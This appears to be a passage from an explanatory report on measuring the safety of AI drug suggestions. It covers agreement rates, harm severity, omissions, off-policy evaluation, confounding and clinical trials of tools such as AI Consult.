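| | Safe for him | Harmful for him |
|---|---|---|
| System agrees (ibuprofen) | His stomach and kidneys are healthy | His kidneys are failing, and the doctor hasn't seen the blood test |
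| System differs (acetaminophen) | He takes no other medicines | He already takes the maximum dose of acetaminophen |

An agreement rate measures how many cases fall in the top row, whereas patient safety depends on how many fall in the right-hand column. If *a* is the agreement rate, *h*<sub>agree</sub> the share of agreeing suggestions that are harmful and *h*<sub>differ</sub> the share of differing suggestions that are harmful, then

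$$\text{harm rate}=a\,h_{\text{agree}}+(1-a)\,h_{\text{differ}}$$

Suppose one system agrees with doctors 80% of the time and another 60%. For both systems, 1% of the suggestions that agree with the doctor's choice are harmful. Of the suggestions that differ from it, 20% are harmful for the first system and 2% for the second. The first system harms 48 patients in 1,000 and the second harms 14, even though the first agrees with doctors more often.

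*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models in the role of doctor, using simulated patients built from the hospital records of 437 people. Each model could ask up to 15 questions before it had to give a diagnosis and a list of drugs. GPT-5 then compared the list with the drugs in the patient's record and flagged any suggested drug that was contraindicated or potentially harmful for that patient.

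| Model | F1 for drugs | Cases with an unsafe drug |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.327 | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.291 | 9.3% |

MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had the second-highest F1 of the 12 models and the worst safety record. GPT-5's suggestions agreed less with the recorded drugs, but they included an unsafe drug in a quarter as many cases. All 12 models had F1 scores between 0.278 and 0.341, so models with similar agreement could differ greatly in safety.

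GPT-5 graded its own answers as well as those of its competitors, which may have biased the results in its favor, although by its grading DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an even lower rate of unsafe drugs. Medical experts checked a sample of the grades for four other models, including MedGemma, and mostly agreed with them. But the experts saw GPT-5's grades before giving their own opinions, which may have made them more likely to agree.

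### When the accepted treatment is wrong

A past prescription can count as the right answer even if the treatment failed. Ssemuyiga, Saru and Aleshinloye (2026), in *Machine learning-driven decision support for antibiotic optimization in typhoid fever*, analysed the records of 1,659 patients treated at one centre, 756 of whom (46%) had an unsuccessful outcome. Exact match would count a system as correct for repeating the antibiotics those 756 patients received, and the CCR would count the same antibiotics as acceptable for similar patients.

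A failed treatment isn't necessarily a harmful one, and some of these patients might have done badly on any antibiotic.

A treatment that was safe for one patient can be dangerous for another. In RxEval, the multiple-choice test built from hospital records, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, which is made from heparin, for a patient with a documented heparin allergy. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a concentrated sugar solution for a patient whose blood sugar was already high. In both cases, the prompt included the relevant fact about the patient.

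Chen and colleagues then collected the 137 answers in which either of two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had chosen a drug that the patient was allergic to. They asked the same questions again with the allergy list repeated at the end of the prompt. In 117 cases (85.4%), the model no longer chose any such drug. The models could apparently identify the drugs to avoid but had failed to use the allergy information earlier in a long prompt.

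This repair is easy and useful, though it left 20 of the errors in place, and a corrected answer could still be wrong in other ways. It would also barely change the exact match rate. The repair removed 59 allergy errors from Gemini 3 Flash's answers to 1,547 questions, so even if every corrected answer had become an exact match, the rate would have risen by less than four percentage points. A developer who tracked only that rate might think the repair was hardly worth making.

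Some of these errors come from missing a fact that the record only implies. GPT-5.4 also chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys have to clear, for a patient whose creatinine level of 2.3 pointed to poor kidney function. The words "kidney failure" didn't appear in the record, so the model had to infer the problem from the blood test, and repeating a list wouldn't help with that.

A system that talks to patients can also miss facts that its questions don't cover. In Niu and colleagues' simulated consultations, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score but failed to cover the patient's past medical history 93% of the time. A suggestion based on such a conversation may match the recorded prescription and still be unsafe, because an illness that rules the drug out may never have come up.

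### Outcomes that nobody observed

Judging suggestions by how patients fared, instead of by agreement, would avoid these problems, but past records only partly allow it. They show what happened after the drug the doctor gave, not what would have happened after a different one.

In Garza and colleagues' test, 61% of the AI's suggestions exactly matched the recorded prescriptions. The other 39%, including every justified deviation, have no observed outcome because the patients never received the suggested treatment.

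Suppose that 61 of 100 suggestions match the record and that 55 of those 61 patients did well. The system's success rate would be 55% if all 39 of the other patients would have done badly on the suggested drug, and 94% if they would all have done well. The record is compatible with any success rate from 55% to 94%.

Researchers can narrow this range by making assumptions. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well one way of choosing treatments would have worked, using records of patients whose treatments somebody chose in another way. The simplest version uses only the patients whose doctor happened to give the drug that the system suggests, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it:

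$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1[\text{suggested}_i=\text{given}_i]}{e_i}\,y_i$$

Here *n* is the number of patients, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if patient *i* recovered and 0 if not. The bracketed term is 1 if the suggestion matches the drug given and 0 otherwise. Dividing by *e*<sub>i</sub>, the probability that doctors give this drug to a patient like *i*, is called inverse-probability weighting.

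In a hypothetical group of 20 patients, ten are mildly ill and ten are severely ill. Doctors usually keep drug B for severe illness, but the system suggests it for everyone.

| Illness | Patients | Received B | Recovered on B | Weight | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 10 |
| Severe | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 5 |

Six of the ten patients who received B recovered, a rate of 60%. Most of those ten were severely ill, whereas the system would give B equally to mildly and severely ill patients. Weighting for this difference raises the estimate to 15 recoveries out of 20, or 75%. This is correct if everyone with mild illness and half of those with severe illness recover on B.

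The estimate is fragile because each of the two mildly ill patients who received B counts as five. If one of them hadn't recovered, the estimate would have dropped from 75% to 50%. Weights get larger when a system suggests drugs that doctors choose less often. For example, a patient who received a drug that doctors choose 5% of the time has a weight of 20.

The method has no information about a drug that doctors never give. This is a particular problem when researchers estimate harm rather than recovery, with *y* equal to 1 for a patient who was injured. Suppose a system suggests a dangerous drug for 24% of patients, and no doctor prescribed it. None of those suggestions matches the record, so they add nothing to the sum, and the formula counts them all as harmless. An evaluator therefore has to report how many suggestions had no counterpart in the records.

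### When doctors know more than the record

Weighting also fails if doctors chose the drug for a reason that affects the outcome but isn't in the record, a problem called *confounding*. In the example above, suppose nobody had recorded how ill the patients were. All 20 would look alike in the data, and half received B, so every weight would be 2. The estimate would be 6 × 2/20, or 60%. Weighting would correct nothing, and B would look worse than it is because doctors gave it to the sickest patients.

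More patients don't solve this. With 20,000 patients in the same proportions, the estimate would be a very precise 60%.

The typhoid study shows how tempting such comparisons can be. Ssemuyiga and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a patient's treatment would succeed, then used it to rank the possible antibiotics for each patient. The program ranked the doctor's choice first in 37.1% of cases. Treatment succeeded for 72.7% of these patients, compared with 32.6% of those whose prescription didn't align with its recommendations.

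The gap between the two groups doesn't show that following the program would more than double the second group's success rate, because the groups may have differed in other ways. If doctors reserved a certain antibiotic for patients who were already getting worse, and the program rarely recommended it, the gap would appear even if all the antibiotics worked equally well. The program's data also include how long each treatment lasted, which a doctor choosing a drug on the first day may not know. And the comparison is partly circular for any patient whose outcome on the drug given was used to train the program.

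The 40-point gap is a good reason to test the program on new patients, but a doctor can't use it to work out how much better a particular patient would do on the program's choice.

### How badly an error could hurt

An agreement rate gives every mismatch the same weight. Suppose two systems each leave out one of the ten drugs a patient should be taking. If one omits a vitamin and the other omits insulin for type 1 diabetes, both have a recall of 0.9, but the missing insulin could kill the patient within days. *Harm severity* is how badly a wrong suggestion could injure the patient, regardless of how often suggestions are wrong.

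Chase, Most and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, measured both agreement and potential harm. In autumn 2023 they gave four language models seven invented intensive care cases and asked for a full list of drugs for each. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed every list without knowing which model had written it. They decided which drugs they would continue, guided by a list of appropriate drugs the panel had agreed on beforehand, and noted whether anything on the model's list could threaten the patient's life.

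| Model | Drugs the reviewers would continue | Reviews reporting a life-threatening suggestion | Cases flagged by at least one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.3% | 8 of 49 (16.3%) | 3 of 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7% | 19 of 49 (38.8%) | 7 of 7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.0% | 14 of 49 (28.6%) | 6 of 7 |
| Claude 2 | 54.6% | 28 of 49 (57.1%) | 7 of 7 |

Reviewers would continue almost the same share of drugs from Llama 2's and Claude 2's lists, but they found life-threatening suggestions twice as often in Claude 2's. They would continue a larger share of GPT-3.5's drugs than Llama 2's, but they also found life-threatening suggestions more often in GPT-3.5's lists.

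All four models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The sample was also smaller than the count of 49 reviews makes it look, because each model wrote only seven lists and seven reviewers judged each one. The reviewers often disagreed about what was life-threatening. Every GPT-3.5 list was flagged by at least one reviewer, but on average fewer than three of the seven flagged a given list.

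Most of the drugs that reviewers would have stopped weren't dangerous. For GPT-4, a typical reviewer found 19 drugs across the seven cases that could be improved on, such as one that needed more daily doses than an alternative, seven with no good reason for use, and one outright error. An evaluator who correctly assumed that most mismatches were mild would still have missed the suggestions that could kill someone.

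A model once recommended 250 mL of very concentrated salt solution for a patient with dangerous pressure in the skull, when the usual amount is 30 mL. The drug is a standard treatment for this emergency, so a test that compared only drug names could have scored the suggestion as correct.

### Harm from what a system leaves out

The man with back pain could also be harmed if the system fails to suggest something he needs, such as a kidney test before he takes more ibuprofen. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that counts both kinds of harm. Its 100 cases are based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect the patients.

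For each case, Wu and colleagues listed many things a doctor might do, including tests, drugs, advice and follow-up. The lists contain 4,249 actions in total. Three physicians independently rated each action in their case on a nine-point scale.

| Rating | What the rating means | When it counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Doctors shouldn't do this | If the system recommends it: severe (1), moderate (2) or mild (3) |
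| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain | Never |
| 7, 8, 9 | Doctors should do this | If the system leaves it out: mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) |

The physicians could also mark actions as equivalent, such as prescribing either of two suitable antibiotics, so that a system could choose either without penalty. Exact match can't allow for such alternatives.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four medical tools that search the literature before they answer. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. The medical search tools did best. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

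A system that recommended nothing would have had a severe error in 37% of the cases. A test that counted only bad suggestions would still have given it a perfect safety score, because the system would never have suggested a dangerous drug. Every system in the main analysis did better than recommending nothing, which matters where patients wait months for a specialist.

No patient received this advice, so these percentages describe potential harm if a doctor followed it as though it were complete. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model they used for grading was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions were of patient advice and follow-up, which a competent doctor might add anyway. But an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, which would tend to lower the percentages.

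The CCR can't detect this kind of omission, because it measures only whether the suggested treatment has a precedent. Recall can detect a missing drug only if the treating doctor prescribed it. If the doctor and the system both left the drug out, the system scores a match.

### Patients who weren't in the test

A safety result also has to hold for patients who weren't tested. Wu and colleagues tested how stable the systems' advice was by making ten variants of each case, changing details that shouldn't affect the recommendations, such as an unrelated item in the medical history. Specialists confirmed that the right actions stayed the same. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases.

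Testing on different patients can also change how systems rank. Niu and colleagues repeated their test with the records of 67 inpatients from a Chinese hospital, mostly adolescents in psychological care. For medication safety and justification, MedGemma ranked last of 12 models in the first test but seventh of 11 in the second, in which GPT-5.5 dropped to last. The overall rankings, which combine eight qualities, changed much less.

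With only 67 patients, chance may explain some of this. But a hospital that used the first set of safety scores to choose a model for its adolescent psychiatric ward could easily have chosen badly.

A system's harm rate depends on the mix of patients, even if its rate for each kind of patient stays the same. Suppose it makes a dangerous suggestion for 0.1% of healthy adults and 2% of people with kidney disease. In a test where 5% of patients have kidney disease, the harm rate is about 0.2%. In a clinic where 40% do, it is about 0.9%. Reporting results separately for high-risk groups would let the clinic estimate the rate for its own patients.

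### What a clean record proves

Developers and regulators sometimes point out that nobody has reported a serious injury. How reassuring this is depends on the number of cases. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

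$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Cases with no harm | Highest rate still plausible | Harmed per million patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If no patient is harmed in 500 cases, the true rate of harm could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. To show that fewer than one patient in 10,000 comes to harm, a developer would need about 30,000 cases with no harm.

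The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every injury. If they catch only half of the harmful cases, the limit for 500 cases doubles to about 1.2%. Many drug injuries are easy to miss because they appear weeks later or look like the illness getting worse.

It also assumes that somebody looked for harm. Doctronic's 99.2% agreement rate from 500 urgent care visits doesn't support even the 0.6% limit, because the rate measures how consistent the treatment plans were, not whether patients were harmed.

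Reviewing 500 patients with allergies, failing kidneys or many medicines will usually reveal more dangerous suggestions than reviewing 500 random patients, because such suggestions are more likely for these groups. The rate found this way applies only to those patients, so evaluators have to reweight it before applying it to everyone.

### Studies with real patients

The most direct evidence comes from giving clinicians an AI system and following their patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, did this with OpenAI. Its tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The clinicians made the final decisions.

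The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one fewer visit with an error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. That difference could have been due to chance.

When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead of physicians, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%. The estimated benefit therefore depended heavily on the rater, and it was larger under GPT-4.1's ratings than under the physicians'.

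Even physicians' ratings may overstate a benefit if the physicians see only the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers with less training than doctors examined each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently, provided the treatment, and later rated both plans without knowing which one had been revised.

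The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients after the feedback, and they overwhelmingly found it helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests supported their view. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't detect significantly more of these conditions.

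A language model can make a written plan more complete and better organised without making it more suitable for the patient. Reviewers who see only the written plan can't easily tell whether it is more suitable or just better written. This weakens any safety argument based on reviewers' approval of written notes, including the clinician reviews that otherwise seem the best way to judge a deviation.

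A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They analysed results for 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
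|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan rated appropriate | more often | less often | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the event was less common with the tool. For treatment failure, the adjusted result favours AI Consult even though the raw percentage is slightly higher with it, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. The adjusted comparison of clinicians accounts for differences between clinics.

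Expert reviewers clearly preferred the treatment plans written with AI Consult, but the trial didn't show that patients did better. The interval for the change in the odds of treatment failure runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* mentions only the better decisions in its headline, but its text reports that patients' outcomes didn't change significantly.

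The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. Independent reviewers examined all 33 deaths and hospital admissions across the study sites and attributed none to the tool. Experts who read 1,000 of its red alerts judged 91.8% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Those 42 alerts went to clinicians, who decided whether to act on them.

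That clinician may be a weaker safeguard than they seem. The experts judged that clinicians were justified in following or not following the red alerts in only 28.4% of cases. In Nigeria, the health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians work through the NOHARM cases, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but they often left out good recommendations the model had given them.

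None of these studies tested an AI system that prescribes on its own, as Doctronic's will for most renewals in the last phase of Utah's pilot. The results at Penda depend on what clinicians did with the advice, including how much of the bad advice they ignored. Without a clinician, patients would lose that protection but also avoid the clinician's own mistakes, and only a new trial could show which effect is larger.

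Such a trial would need more than 20,000 patients, about twice as many as the Penda trial had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. It would need more than 100,000 to have the same chance of detecting a fall in deaths and hospital admissions from 0.4% to 0.3%. Randomising clinicians instead of individual patients would raise both numbers. For the rarest and most serious injuries, evaluators will therefore still have to search the system's suggestions for dangerous ones before patients receive them.
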